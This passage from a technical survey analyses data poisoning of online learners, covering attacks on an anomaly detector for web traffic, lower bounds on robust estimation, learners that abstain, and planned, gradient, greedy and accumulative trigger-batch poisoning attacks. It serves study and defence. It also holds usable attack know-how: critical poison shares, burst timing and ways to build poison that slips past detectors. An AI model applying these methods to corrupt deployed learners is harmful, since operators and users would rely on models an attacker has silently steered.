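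The formula describes an average, and single runs fluctuate around it. Kloft and Laskov prove that these fluctuations vanish as the window grows. For a share of 5%, their bound on the long-run standard deviation is about 0.002 radii with a window of 100,000, but about 0.024 with a window of 1,000, which is nearly half of the displacement. Their statement that an attack with too small a share fails even with infinite effort holds only for the average. If the window is short, an attacker whose target lies slightly beyond the limit can wait for a lucky run of samples.

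### When the detector starts to reject clean samples

The assumption that the detector accepts every clean sample leaves out a feedback loop. As the centre moves towards the target, clean samples on the far side fall outside the radius and the detector discards them. These samples would have pulled the centre back most strongly, so without them the centre moves further and more clean samples fall outside.

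In an extreme case, half of the clean samples lie 0.98 radii to the left of the original centre and half lie 0.98 radii to the right. The attacker controls 5% of the stream and pushes the centre to the right. Once the centre has moved by more than 0.02 radii, the detector rejects every clean sample on the left, while the clean samples on the right pull the centre in the attacker's direction. With a long window, the centre comes to rest about 1.09 radii from where it started, which is about twenty times the formula's limit.

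Such an attack also produces a flood of false alarms, since the detector rejects half of all clean samples. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap. If the detector would reject more than a fraction α of clean samples, it goes back to a safe earlier state. With this cap, they prove that the average displacement is at most

(ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α))

The bound again comes from setting the push equal to the pull, but rejecting clean samples changes both. Up to a fraction α of the clean samples no longer act on the centre, so the pull falls from (1 − ε)D to as little as (1 − ε)(1 − α)D. The rejected samples also come mostly from the far side, so the remaining ones no longer average out at the original centre. This adds at most (1 − ε)α to the push.

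For an attacker share of 5%, the bound is 0.053 radii with no false alarms, 0.058 with a cap of 0.5% and 0.063 with a cap of 1%. A tight cap brings the bound almost back to ε/(1 − ε) but no lower, so an attacker with a large enough share can still succeed without triggering the cap.

The cap requires the operator to know how many alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing the incoming data for a period such as 24 hours, estimating the false-alarm rate, and only then letting the detector learn from the data. A threshold that is too low would switch off learning almost permanently. An attacker might also send junk to cause alarms, but Kloft and Laskov leave this type of attack out of their analysis.

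### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew 2,950 at random as clean data (Kloft and Laskov 2012, the journal version of the paper). They generated the malicious data with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing the security of computer systems. It consisted of 69 attack instances from 20 classes, with each class exploiting a different weakness in web software.

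They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains. There are 256³, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so each request becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions. They scaled all the points to the same length so that long requests would not look anomalous just because of their size.

But an attacker has to send an actual request, and most points in this space do not correspond to one. Finding the request that best matches a given point is computationally intractable in general. Kloft and Laskov approximated the ideal poison by joining pieces of normal requests, and suggested hiding the result in a part of a web request that servers ignore. The resulting requests can be conspicuously long.

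The approximation roughly halved the attack's speed, but the attack still worked. An attacker with full control of the data needed poison equal to 2–35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, against a detector that stored 250 requests and removed the nearest one each time.

To find the share an attacker would need, Kloft and Laskov computed the centre of 1,000 clean requests and set the radius so that 0.1% of clean requests fell outside. They then measured the typical distance from each class of exploit to the boundary and converted it into a critical share with the formula D/(1 + D). The table shows five of the 20 classes.

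| Exploit | Distance to the boundary in radii | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| PHP include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Edirectory host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

These two values, 5.5% and 15.2%, are the lowest and highest among all 20 classes. Fifteen of them need between 13% and 15.2%. The text of the 2010 report gives the range as 5–20%, but the 5–15% given in the shorter conference paper, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), fits the data better. The shares are far below 50% because every exploit lies less than a fifth of a radius outside the boundary.

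Kloft and Laskov checked two of the predicted critical shares by simulating attacks on the detector. The predicted share for the WebDAV exploit was 15.2%, and the attack failed at 5%, 10% and 14% but succeeded at 16%. The predicted share for the ALT-N exploit was 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% but succeeded at 6%. The formula was therefore accurate for both the nearest and the farthest exploit.

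To find a workable cap on false alarms, they also ran attacks with different attacker shares for 10,000 steps and measured the false-alarm rate on 500 separate clean requests. They concluded that a cap of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. That is only two or three false alarms in 500 requests, so a live system would need far more clean data to measure the rate reliably. With this cap, the guarantee rules out success, on average, for attacker shares below about 14.8% instead of the table's 15.2% for the WebDAV exploit, and below about 5.0% instead of 5.5% for the ALT-N exploit.

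Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5% or more of the traffic would be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site. But it would have been cheap on the server they recorded, which received about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker would have needed about 840 extra requests a day to reach the lowest critical share and about 2,600 to reach the highest. Even the larger number is fewer than two requests a minute.

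### Assumptions behind the limit

The limit of ε/(1 − ε) depends most on the timing of the poison. In the model, poisoned samples arrive at random, so clean samples keep arriving between them and pull the centre back. If the attacker can send a burst, the full-control result applies for as long as the burst lasts. With a window of 1,000, 179 poisoned requests in a row move the centre by 0.179 radii, enough for any exploit in the test. Those requests are about 1.2% of a day's traffic on the recorded server, where a clean request arrived about every six seconds. The limit on the attacker's share must therefore hold within each window, as with any constant step size.

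The clean data must also keep the same average. Kloft and Laskov assume that clean samples always centre on the starting point, although they justify a fixed window by the need to follow changing traffic. If normal traffic drifts towards the attacker's target, the clean samples move the centre part of the way, and the attacker has less distance to cover. A detector that starts from poisoned data has a similar problem, because the theory measures displacement from a clean starting point.

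The proof for the false-alarm cap also assumes that clean data are symmetric around the original centre in the attack direction. Otherwise, rejecting samples or resetting the detector could favour one side. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this assumption can fail when the detector uses a nonlinear kernel, which maps samples into another space, called the feature space, so that a simple radius can enclose a complicated region.

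Nonlinear kernels also make it harder to build the poison. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* objects that, with these kernels, Kloft and Laskov's method constructs the poisoned samples only in the feature space. A real attacker has to send actual inputs and cannot choose points in that space directly. The objection weakens the claim that the attack is practical, but the upper limit on the damage still holds because an attacker with fewer options cannot do more damage. The objection does not apply to the web-traffic attacks, for which Kloft and Laskov used a linear kernel and built their poison from real requests.

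Finally, the limit is proportional to the radius, and a radius that covers nearly all clean data can be large. Suppose the data is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and r is set so that 99.9% of samples lie inside. In one dimension r is about 3.3, so a 5% attacker moves the centre by about 0.17 standard deviations. In 100 dimensions r is about 12.2, and the same attacker moves it by about 0.64. Some of this damage is specific to the simple average, but no learner can avoid all of it. Clipping, which shortens large updates instead of discarding the samples, also limits how far each sample can move the centre, but a limit high enough to leave nearly all clean updates unchanged can likewise be large.

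## Damage that no learner can avoid

An attacker who supplies a fixed share of the samples can mislead even a learner with unlimited data and computing time by making two different clean distributions produce the same stream. The learner then cannot tell which distribution is real, so any single answer is wrong for at least one of them.

### Two clean distributions, one stream

Suppose that the clean samples follow either P₁ or P₂, and that poison arrives at random, as in Huber contamination. The attacker needs two poison distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, for which

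(1 − ε) P₁ + ε Q₁ = (1 − ε) P₂ + ε Q₂

Suppose the clean distribution is either P₁ or P₂. If it is P₁, the attacker adds values that are more common under P₂, in amounts that make up the difference. If it is P₂, the attacker does the reverse. A share of ε is enough to make the two cases look the same to the learner whenever the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, is at most ε/(1 − ε). Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) use this condition in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* to prove a general lower bound for contaminated data. For a share of 5%, the largest such distance is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

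The attacker does not need to see the data or the learner. A longer stream does not help the learner, because each sample has the same distribution in both cases.

If the distance between the two distributions is larger, a learner can eventually tell them apart. For example, normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1 are 0.38 apart, so an attacker needs about 28% of the stream to make them look alike.

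### The error in an estimated mean

Suppose that the clean data are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a variance of 1, and that their mean is either −b or b. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 2Φ(b) − 1, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below b. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

Φ(b) = 1/2 + ε / (2(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.05, b is about 0.066. An estimate of 0 is wrong by 0.066 whichever of the two means is true, and any other estimate is further from one of them. For small shares b is about 1.25 ε, so the unavoidable error is of order ε. With enough data, the median does no worse than this. The same attacker could cause an error of 0.17 standard deviations in the centroid detector from the previous section, about two and a half times as much.

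More data reduce the error only up to a point. Chen and colleagues prove that when a learner estimates a mean with p components from n samples, and a share ε of the samples is poisoned, the squared error can reach a constant times the larger of p/n and ε². The term p/n is the usual sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, while ε² stays the same. If 5% of the samples are poisoned, the two terms are equal at 400 samples per component. Beyond that, ε² is larger, and more data no longer lower the bound.

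The unavoidable error is larger if the learner knows only that the variance is at most 1, because rare extreme values may then be genuine. In one case, every clean sample is 0, and an attacker who controls a share ε = 5% of the stream always sends 1/√ε, or about 4.47. In a second case, the clean distribution itself gives 4.47 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, and the attacker sends samples from the same distribution. Both streams consist of 95% zeros and 5% copies of 4.47, so the learner cannot tell them apart. The true mean is 0 in the first case and ε × 1/√ε = √ε, or about 0.224, in the second, where the clean variance is 0.95 and so within the limit. The learner's estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 0.112 in one of the two cases.

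The attacker can do about twice as much damage by sending outliers on the opposite side from the genuine ones. Suppose one clean sample in 19 is −4.48, the rest are 0, and the attacker always sends +4.48. The stream is then 90% zeros, with 5% of samples at each extreme. The same stream results if the clean outliers are +4.48 and the attacker sends −4.48. The clean mean could therefore be −0.236 or +0.236, and any estimate is off by at least 0.236 in one of the two cases. In general, this construction forces an error of √(ε/(1 − 2ε)).

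The table gives the unavoidable error in standard deviations for several shares.

| Share ε | Gaussian data | Data with variance at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Reducing the attacker's share from 5% to 1% cuts the Gaussian error by a factor of about five, but the other error only by a factor of 2.3.

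These limits also matter for learners that estimate more than an average. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gradient of the expected loss is a mean over the clean distribution. A learner that follows gradients therefore estimates a mean at each step. If clean samples occasionally produce very large gradients, the relevant limit is of order √ε.

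### Why one half is a barrier

Both errors in the table grow without bound as the attacker's share approaches one half. At one half, ε/(1 − ε) equals 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so the attacker can make any two clean distributions look alike. If the clean samples cluster around 0, the attacker can send an identical cluster around 1,000. The learner can report both clusters, but it cannot tell which one is clean.

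For Gaussian data, the error grows slowly as the attacker's share ε approaches one half. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that the best possible squared error is of order log(1/(1 − 2ε)) for shares between one fifth and one half, which is why the entry for 49% is only about two standard deviations.

The limit on what a learner can achieve may not apply if it has information from outside the stream, such as the clean centre from which the centroid detector starts or the guarantee of correct labels under p-tampering.

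### The limit for classifiers

The same argument limits classification. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can guarantee an error rate below γ only if the attacker's share is below γ/(1 + γ). A learner can therefore guarantee 90% accuracy only if the share is below 9.1%. Equivalently, an attacker with a share of ε can force an error rate of at least ε/(1 − ε).

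Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short proof that needs only two inputs, u and v, and two candidate rules that agree on u but disagree on v. Applied to a spam filter and a 5% attacker, it works as follows:

1. One clean message in 19 is of type v, and the rest are of type u.
2. The attacker always sends v with the wrong label.
3. Out of 1,000 messages, on average 900 are of type u, 50 are of type v with the correct label, and 50 are of type v with the wrong label.
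4. If the other rule is true, the correct and wrong labels for v change places, but the filter receives the same mixture.

The filter misclassifies every clean v under one of the two rules, whichever label it assigns to v. These make up one in 19 clean messages, or 5.3%. The attack works because the attacker puts all the poison on a rare type of input. If 5% of all labels were instead wrong at random, correct labels for v would outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Given enough data, learners can tolerate random label errors at any rate below one half.

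Kearns and Li's limit holds for almost any set of candidate rules, but it assumes that the learner must work for every distribution of inputs. The figure of ε/(1 − ε) also assumes that the learner gives a fixed answer for each input. A filter that labels v by tossing a coin is wrong on v half the time under either rule, so its overall error rate is only 2.6%. Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomised answers can bring the error arbitrarily close to half of ε/(1 − ε) for every set of rules learnable from clean data. Earlier work had shown that no learner can do better.

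In the nasty noise model, the attacker chooses which samples to replace. If the attacker replaces a share ε of them, the best error a learner can guarantee is about 2ε with fixed answers and 1.5ε with randomised ones. Blanc shows that this error falls to ε if the learner also knows the clean distribution of inputs. For an attacker who controls 5% of the samples, the three errors are about 10%, 7.5% and 5%.

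### Losses that never average out

In sequential prediction, the learner must label each input before it sees the correct label, and its mistakes accumulate over T rounds. In the spam example, any guess about a clean message of type v is right under one rule and wrong under the other. These messages make up a fraction ε of the stream, so the expected mistakes on them under the two rules add up to εT. Under at least one rule, the filter therefore makes at least εT/2 mistakes on clean messages on average.

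If the attacker controls 5% of a million rounds, that is 25,000 mistakes, an average error rate of 2.5%. This rate stays the same however long the stream is. Without poison, the filter could learn the correct label for v from a single example.

A learner that predicts numbers also suffers unavoidable damage. An unavoidable error of b in the mean adds at least b² to the expected squared loss on each clean round. If the attacker controls 5% of the stream, the added loss is about 0.004 for Gaussian data and 0.056 for data with a variance of at most 1, even when the learner's regret is low.

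### Learners that may abstain

Even correctly labelled poisoned samples can keep causing mistakes if the learner must predict a label for every input. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 whenever the input is above an unknown threshold. On clean data, a learner makes about log T mistakes. But an attacker can keep sending the midpoint of the interval in which the threshold might still lie. If the threshold was drawn at random, the learner can do no better than guess on these inputs, so εT poisoned samples cause about εT/2 mistakes.

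*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that may abstain from predicting. Clean inputs come independently from one distribution, and the attacker can inject any number of other inputs, but all labels are correct. A wrong prediction always counts as an error, while an abstention counts only if the input was clean. The learner never finds out which inputs were clean.

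In the threshold example, the learner can avoid all mistakes by abstaining whenever the labels so far leave the answer open. Injected inputs can only narrow the interval where the answer is open, so the learner abstains on a clean input only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier clean input on its side. For the n-th clean input, this has probability at most 2/n, so on average the learner abstains on fewer than 30 clean inputs in a million rounds.

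This caution fails for more complicated rules. If the positive inputs might include a tiny interval that contains no samples so far, the learner can never be certain about a new input between two negative ones, so it must sometimes guess and learn from its mistakes.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give such a learner for the case where it knows the clean distribution of inputs. It keeps a score for the variety among the rules still in play, based on how often they can label small groups of random clean inputs in every possible way. For each new input, it calculates what the score would be after either label:

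- If both labels would leave more than three quarters of the score, the learner abstains.
- Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave the higher score. If the prediction is wrong, the score falls by at least a quarter.

The score has a finite starting value and cannot fall below 1, which limits the number of mistakes. The limit depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest group of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1, and for linear classifiers with p features, it is p + 1. In a million rounds, the learner makes at most about 48d mistakes and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average. The earlier method of Goel and colleagues had bounds of d² log T mistakes and 6d abstentions on clean inputs over T rounds.

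### When the clean distribution is unknown

Learners rarely know the clean distribution in advance, which makes the problem much harder. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that without this knowledge, mistakes and abstentions on clean examples can total at least order √T, even when d is 1.

Their proof again relies on streams that look alike. The attacker divides the T rounds into about √T blocks. One block, chosen at random, contains the clean samples, and the attacker fills the others with inputs that don't reveal which block is clean. The rules are such that a prediction on a new input is wrong with probability about 1/√T. Abstaining is wrong with similar probability, because the current block is the clean one with probability about 1/√T. Each round therefore adds about 1/√T to the learner's expected loss whatever the learner does, and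 the total over T rounds is of order √T.

In a stream of a million samples, this attacker supplies about 99.9%. The proof does not show that an attacker who controls 5% of the stream could do the same damage.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first learner that handles every set of rules with finite VC dimension d when the clean distribution is unknown. Its combined error grows roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to the order of √(dT), the best possible rate. A designer can also accept more mistakes in return for fewer abstentions on clean examples, or the reverse.

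Both results assume an oblivious attacker. For adaptive attackers, Blanchard and colleagues prove guarantees only for sets of rules with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. Their bound for linear classifiers includes a term p⁵ (log T)⁵. With ten features (p) and a million rounds (T), this term is far larger than the number of rounds, so the bound is of little use for a stream of that size.

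Abstaining removes the steady loss from correctly labelled poison, because the number of errors no longer grows in proportion to the number of injected samples. The attacker can still trigger abstentions, which carry no penalty in the model. That assumption suits a processor that guesses which instructions to run next, an example used by Blanchard and colleagues, because a processor that abstains only waits, as an ordinary one would. It suits a moderation service less well if a person has to review each abstention.

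False labels cause a steady loss again. In the spam example, a filter that abstains on every message of type v avoids the 25,000 mistakes but leaves 50,000 clean messages in a million unclassified.

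## How an attacker chooses the poisoned samples

The simplest attacks follow a fixed rule. Suppose that a learner fits a linear model with squared loss, and that the correct label for an input x is w·x. An attacker with a share ε takes ordinary inputs and replaces each correct label with −M times its value. The average label at x is then

(1 − ε) w·x − εM w·x = (1 − ε − εM) w·x

so the learned weights settle, on average, at 1 − ε − εM times the true ones. An attacker who controls 5% of the stream reverses the model once M exceeds 19, because 0.05 × 19 cancels the remaining 0.95. With 1% of the stream, M has to exceed 99.

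If the learner checks that each label has a plausible size for its input, M is at most 1, and a 5% attacker can shrink the weights by only a tenth unless it also sends unusually large inputs. An input enters the gradient twice, once through the prediction error and once as a multiplier, so its influence grows with the square of its size. If the model has one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, a 5% attacker can reverse the sign of the model's weight by sending inputs of about ±4.4 with the sign of each label flipped.

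Once the learner limits inputs as well as labels, each poisoned sample does little damage. The attacker then has to plan the samples as a sequence, because each one changes how the model responds to the next.

### Poisoning as a control problem

In a control problem, a controller repeatedly observes the state of a system and chooses an action to collect as much reward as possible over time. In a poisoning attack, the state is the learner's current parameters θ, the action is the poisoned sample, and the learner's update rule determines the next state. The reward measures how well the model serves the attacker's aim.

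Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, set the problem up in this way, with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. Their attacker sees each clean sample x before the learner does and may replace it with another sample a. Each step costs

κ g(θ) + (the size of the change from x to a)

where g measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal, and κ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the size of the changes. The attacker minimises the sum of these costs, with each later step counting slightly less than the one before.

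The function g depends on the attacker's aim. In a targeted attack, g is the distance from the current parameters to the ones the attacker has chosen. If the attacker only wants to spoil the model, g is minus the distance from a good model. In a backdoor attack, g is the loss on special examples that the attacker wants the model to get wrong in a particular way.

In this version the attacker may alter every sample, subject to a penalty, rather than only a fixed share. The same framework can model a fixed share if the attacker's action reaches the learner only with probability ε, as Bose and colleagues assume when they compute worst-case guarantees.

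A greedy attacker looks only one step ahead. In the centroid attack, it does as well as an attacker who plans further ahead, because the largest possible gain per sample is the same wherever the centre is. But when changes to samples are heavily penalised, a greedy attacker can do much worse than one who plans. For example, suppose a learner estimates a mean with a step size of 0.01, and an attacker shifts every sample by δ towards a target at distance L from the true mean. The attacker's penalty at each step is δ² plus 10 times the squared distance between the next estimate and the target.

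- The greedy attacker counts only the effect on the next estimate, which moves by 0.01δ. The costs balance when δ = 10 × 0.01 × (L − δ), so δ is about 0.09L.
- An attacker who plans ahead also counts the effect on all later estimates. If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, these effects add up to about 0.50δ. The costs now balance when δ = 10 × 0.50 × (L − δ), so δ is about 0.83L.

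A constant shift of δ eventually moves the estimate by δ. The greedy attacker therefore moves the estimate 9% of the way to the target, and the planner moves it 83%.

### Gradient attacks on a known stream

An attacker who knows the whole stream in advance can optimise all the poisoned samples together. Wang and Chaudhuri do this for a linear classifier that learns by online gradient descent. Their attacker may modify at most K samples, and every feature of a modified sample must stay between −1 and 1.

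Their method starts with some poisoned stream and improves it step by step:

1. Run the learner on the current stream.
2. Measure the attacker's success with a smooth function. The error rate itself is unsuitable because it does not respond to tiny changes in the weights. Wang and Chaudhuri take 200 separate examples, invert their labels, and score how well the model fits the inverted labels.
3. Calculate how a small change in each sample would alter the score. A change to sample i alters the weights at the next step, which alter the weights after that, and so on to the end. The chain rule of calculus multiplies these effects together.
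4. Move the chosen samples a little in the direction that raises the score, pull them back into the permitted range if necessary, and repeat.

Working backwards from the end of the stream avoids most of the computation in step 3, because the effects of neighbouring samples pass through the same later updates. The attacker also never has to change a label. The logistic update depends only on the product of label and input, so reversing the sign of every feature has the same effect as flipping the label.

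The attacker must also decide which samples to modify. There are more than 10⁵⁵ ways to pick 40 samples out of 400, so Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts.

The incremental attack finds the sample whose modification would currently help the attacker most, changes it slightly, and repeats. It stops when it has modified K different samples or can make no further progress. The attack is slow and can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves.

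The interval attack modifies K consecutive samples. It tries different starting points, optimises all K samples in each interval together, and keeps the interval with the best result.

The teach-and-reinforce attack modifies the first samples of the stream and spreads its remaining modifications evenly over the rest. With 40 modifications in a stream of 400, for example, it might change the first 20 samples and then every 19th one. The attacker tries several ways of dividing the modifications, including spreading all of them evenly over the whole stream.

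Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on artificial two-dimensional data, two sets of images and a set of spam emails. Every stream had 400 samples, and the learners were more than 90% accurate without poison. The incremental and interval attacks were generally the most effective when only the final model mattered, while teach-and-reinforce generally worked best when the whole run mattered. Except on the artificial data, the gradient attacks clearly beat both simple label flipping and an attack designed for offline learning that ignored the order of the samples.

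The best positions to poison depended on the step size. When only the final model mattered and the step size was constant or fell as 1/√t, the incremental and interval attacks mostly changed samples near the end. When the step size fell as 1/t, making the first step 400 times as long as the last, they changed samples at the beginning. If the attacker wanted to do damage throughout the run, early samples became good targets for all three kinds of step size. On the image data, however, the incremental attack spread its changes more evenly when the step size was constant or fell as 1/√t.

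These attacks give a good idea of the worst case, but they assume the attacker knows all future samples and can choose where in the stream to put the poisoned ones. The attacker cannot make that choice if the poisoned samples arrive at random.

### Planning without knowing the future

Zhang and colleagues remove the assumption that the attacker knows the future. Their attacker knows the update rule, the current model and the samples so far, and estimates the rest. Their main method is model predictive control, a standard technique in the car and chemical industries. For each new sample, the attacker does the following:

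1. Draw an imaginary future stream from the clean samples seen so far.
2. Find the sequence of poisoned samples that would minimise the total cost on that stream over a fixed number of steps.
3. Send only the first poisoned sample of the sequence.
4. Observe how the learner responds, add the newest clean sample to the collection, and plan again.

Repeated planning corrects for wrong guesses about the future. One imaginary stream per step was enough in their experiments.

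The other method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. One neural network takes the current model and a clean sample and proposes a poisoned sample. Another estimates how well that choice serves the attacker in the long run. The attacker trains both networks on a simulated learner before the attack and then uses them without further training. This method does not require a formula for the update rule, so it also suits an attacker who can only observe how a learner behaves.

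In one test, the clean data formed two clusters of numbers around −1 and +1. The learner estimated the two cluster centres with a step size of 0.01, starting from −2 and +2. The attacker wanted to move these estimates outwards to −3 and +3, while clean data pulled them inwards. The table gives the attacker's total cost over 500 samples.

| Attack | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
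| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The planner came within 1% of the clairvoyant attacker, so knowing the future samples gave an attacker very little advantage. The greedy attacker changed each sample only slightly and failed to move the centres to their targets. The planner made large changes early to move the centres quickly to their targets, then needed only small ones to hold them there.

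Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ten real datasets, half with logistic regression and half with clustering. Planning matched the clairvoyant attacker on the seven datasets where it looked 80 steps ahead. On the other three, it could look only 20 steps ahead because computing time was limited, and reinforcement learning did better than planning. On all ten, the greedy attack was only slightly better than no attack.

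The researchers allowed planning up to 24 hours on a 12-core processor for 300 samples, or almost five minutes per sample, which is too slow for a fast stream. Reinforcement learning needs the 24 hours only once, before the attack begins.

The researchers also prove a limit on how much an attacker loses by estimating the clean distribution instead of knowing it. With their discount of 1% per step, the limit is 9,900 times the error of the estimate multiplied by the largest cost of a single step. The total cost cannot exceed 100 times that largest cost, so the limit is informative only if the error is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence that an attacker needs only an estimate.

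### When a greedy attack is nearly optimal

Greedy attacks can work well if the attacker gives the next step enough weight. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) multiply the cost at the next step by roughly the number of steps for which the learner remembers a sample. In the earlier example, where the learner's step size is 0.01, multiplying by 100 would raise the greedy displacement from 9% to 91% of the distance to the target, which is the best choice for an attacker who does not discount future costs.

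Margiotta and colleagues study attacks on labels. A fixed model, called the teacher, supplies the correct labels, and the learner is the student. The attacker has a target model and mixes its labels with the correct ones:

new label = (1 − a) × correct label + a × target label

The labels are clean when a = 0 and match the target's when a = 1. The attacker may change every label, but larger changes carry a larger penalty. The parameter C weights this penalty relative to the penalty for missing the target, so a low C describes a strong attack.

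For a linear learner that receives very large batches, a short calculation gives the outcome. If the attacker always uses the same a, the learner eventually moves a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the target. The remaining distance costs (1 − a)² and the changes to the labels cost C a², in the same units. The sum is smallest at

a = 1 / (C + 1)

which is also the steady-state displacement, as a fraction of the distance to the target. At C = 3 the learner moves a quarter of the way, and at C = 1 it moves half of the way.

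The half-way point matters for a two-class task in which the attacker wants every answer reversed. The target weights are then minus the teacher's, and a learner with displacement d has 1 − 2d times the teacher's weights. As long as d is below one half, the weights have the right signs and every answer is correct. Above one half, every answer is wrong. Accuracy therefore collapses from 100% to zero when C falls below 1. (The formula in the paper has the two cases the wrong way round, but its derivation and experiments agree with this account.)

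In this idealised case, an operator who watches accuracy would see no warning before the collapse. The weights shrink steadily as the attack grows stronger, so the size of the learner's outputs would reveal the attack earlier.

### Why small batches help the attacker

Smaller batches make a greedy attack more effective. For Gaussian inputs and batches of P samples, Margiotta and colleagues calculate the displacement of the learner's average weights as

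1 / (C × P/(P + 2) + 1)

At C = 1, this gives 0.5 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.75 for single samples. The attacker also changes the labels less for single samples, where a averages 0.25, than for very large batches, where it averages 0.5.

The advantage comes from choosing the value of *a* separately for each input. Changing a label moves the model furthest in the desired direction when the teacher and the target disagree strongly about the input. An attacker who handles one sample at a time can change the labels of such inputs a lot and barely change the others. In a large batch, the same *a* applies to all labels, so the attacker can't do this. If the attacker can set *a* separately for every label in the batch, the displacement is 0.75 again, whatever the batch size.

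With small batches, the learner also fluctuates around its average position. It is sometimes on the correct side of the halfway point and sometimes on the wrong side, so average accuracy falls gradually as C decreases.

Margiotta and colleagues compared the greedy attack with three others: one with a constant value of a, one using reinforcement learning and a clairvoyant one. On artificial data, the greedy attack's long-run cost was just above the clairvoyant attack's, and the constant attack had the highest cost. They compared the greedy and clairvoyant attacks only on simple models, because finding the best clairvoyant attack on a neural network was too hard.

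Greedy attacks, once strong enough, made accuracy collapse in all four image classifiers tested. Two models learned to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The other two were larger networks that learned to tell cats from dogs, and only their last layer kept learning. None of the four had a defence, and the attacker could change every label.

### When the attacker reaches only part of each batch

Margiotta and colleagues also consider an attacker who can change only a fraction of the labels in each batch. This is the closest they come to a fixed share. If the fraction is ε, the displacement is

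1 / (C × P/(εP + 2) + 1)

and for very large batches this is close to ε/(C + ε). At C = 1, an attacker with a 5% share moves the learner about 5% of the way to the target. In batches of 20 with one poisoned sample each, the same share moves it 13% of the way. The formula assumes that the attacker ignores the clean samples when choosing a, and it matched simulations with batches of 100.

In very large batches, accuracy now collapses only when C falls below ε. For a 5% attacker, this threshold is 0.05 instead of 1. At C = 0.05, a is 10, and the attacker replaces a correct label y with (1 − 10)y + 10(−y), or −19y. The factor of 19 matches the threshold M = 19 in the example at the start of the section.

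If the poisoned samples are random, a small share can therefore cause a collapse only with extreme labels. When the learner accepts no labels more extreme than the target's own, a is at most 1, and a 5% attacker moves a linear learner at most 5% of the way to the target. An attacker who can choose which samples to relabel can move the learner further by picking those with large inputs, which have more influence. With one Gaussian feature, relabelling the 5% of samples whose inputs are furthest from zero moves the learner about 28% of the way, which is still not enough to cause a collapse.

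Recent work uses greedy attacks to test defences. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) studies networks of computers that jointly learn to rank search results. Its strongest attacker has a copy of the victim's model and search history. It simulates the victim's next update, reverses its direction, and adjusts it to get past the defence. This attacker sends model updates instead of samples, which gives it more freedom than an attacker who can only submit data.

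### Preparing the model for a trigger batch

A greedy attack usually lowers accuracy gradually, so an operator has time to stop it. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that keeps accuracy almost unchanged until a single update causes most of the drop. First, in the accumulative phase, slightly altered samples make the model sensitive to a particular batch of data. The attacker then lets the model learn from this trigger batch, which may itself be clean.

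The attack exploits how one update affects the loss on other data. If the learner takes a small step on the trigger batch, the loss on test data changes by approximately

−η (gradient on the test data) · (gradient on the trigger batch)

In an unpoisoned model, the gradients of the trigger-batch loss and the test loss point in similar directions, so an update on the trigger batch also reduces the test loss. The accumulative phase of the attack changes the model's parameters until the two gradients point in opposite directions. An update that improves the fit to the trigger batch then increases the test loss.

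Each altered batch in the accumulative phase has to produce a gradient that resembles the clean batch's, to maintain accuracy, and also push the two gradients further apart. The attacker recalculates the alterations for every batch from the current model.

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model first trained on clean data for 40 passes through the training set. During the accumulative phase that followed, the attacker made barely visible changes to images and stopped if accuracy fell below about 80%.

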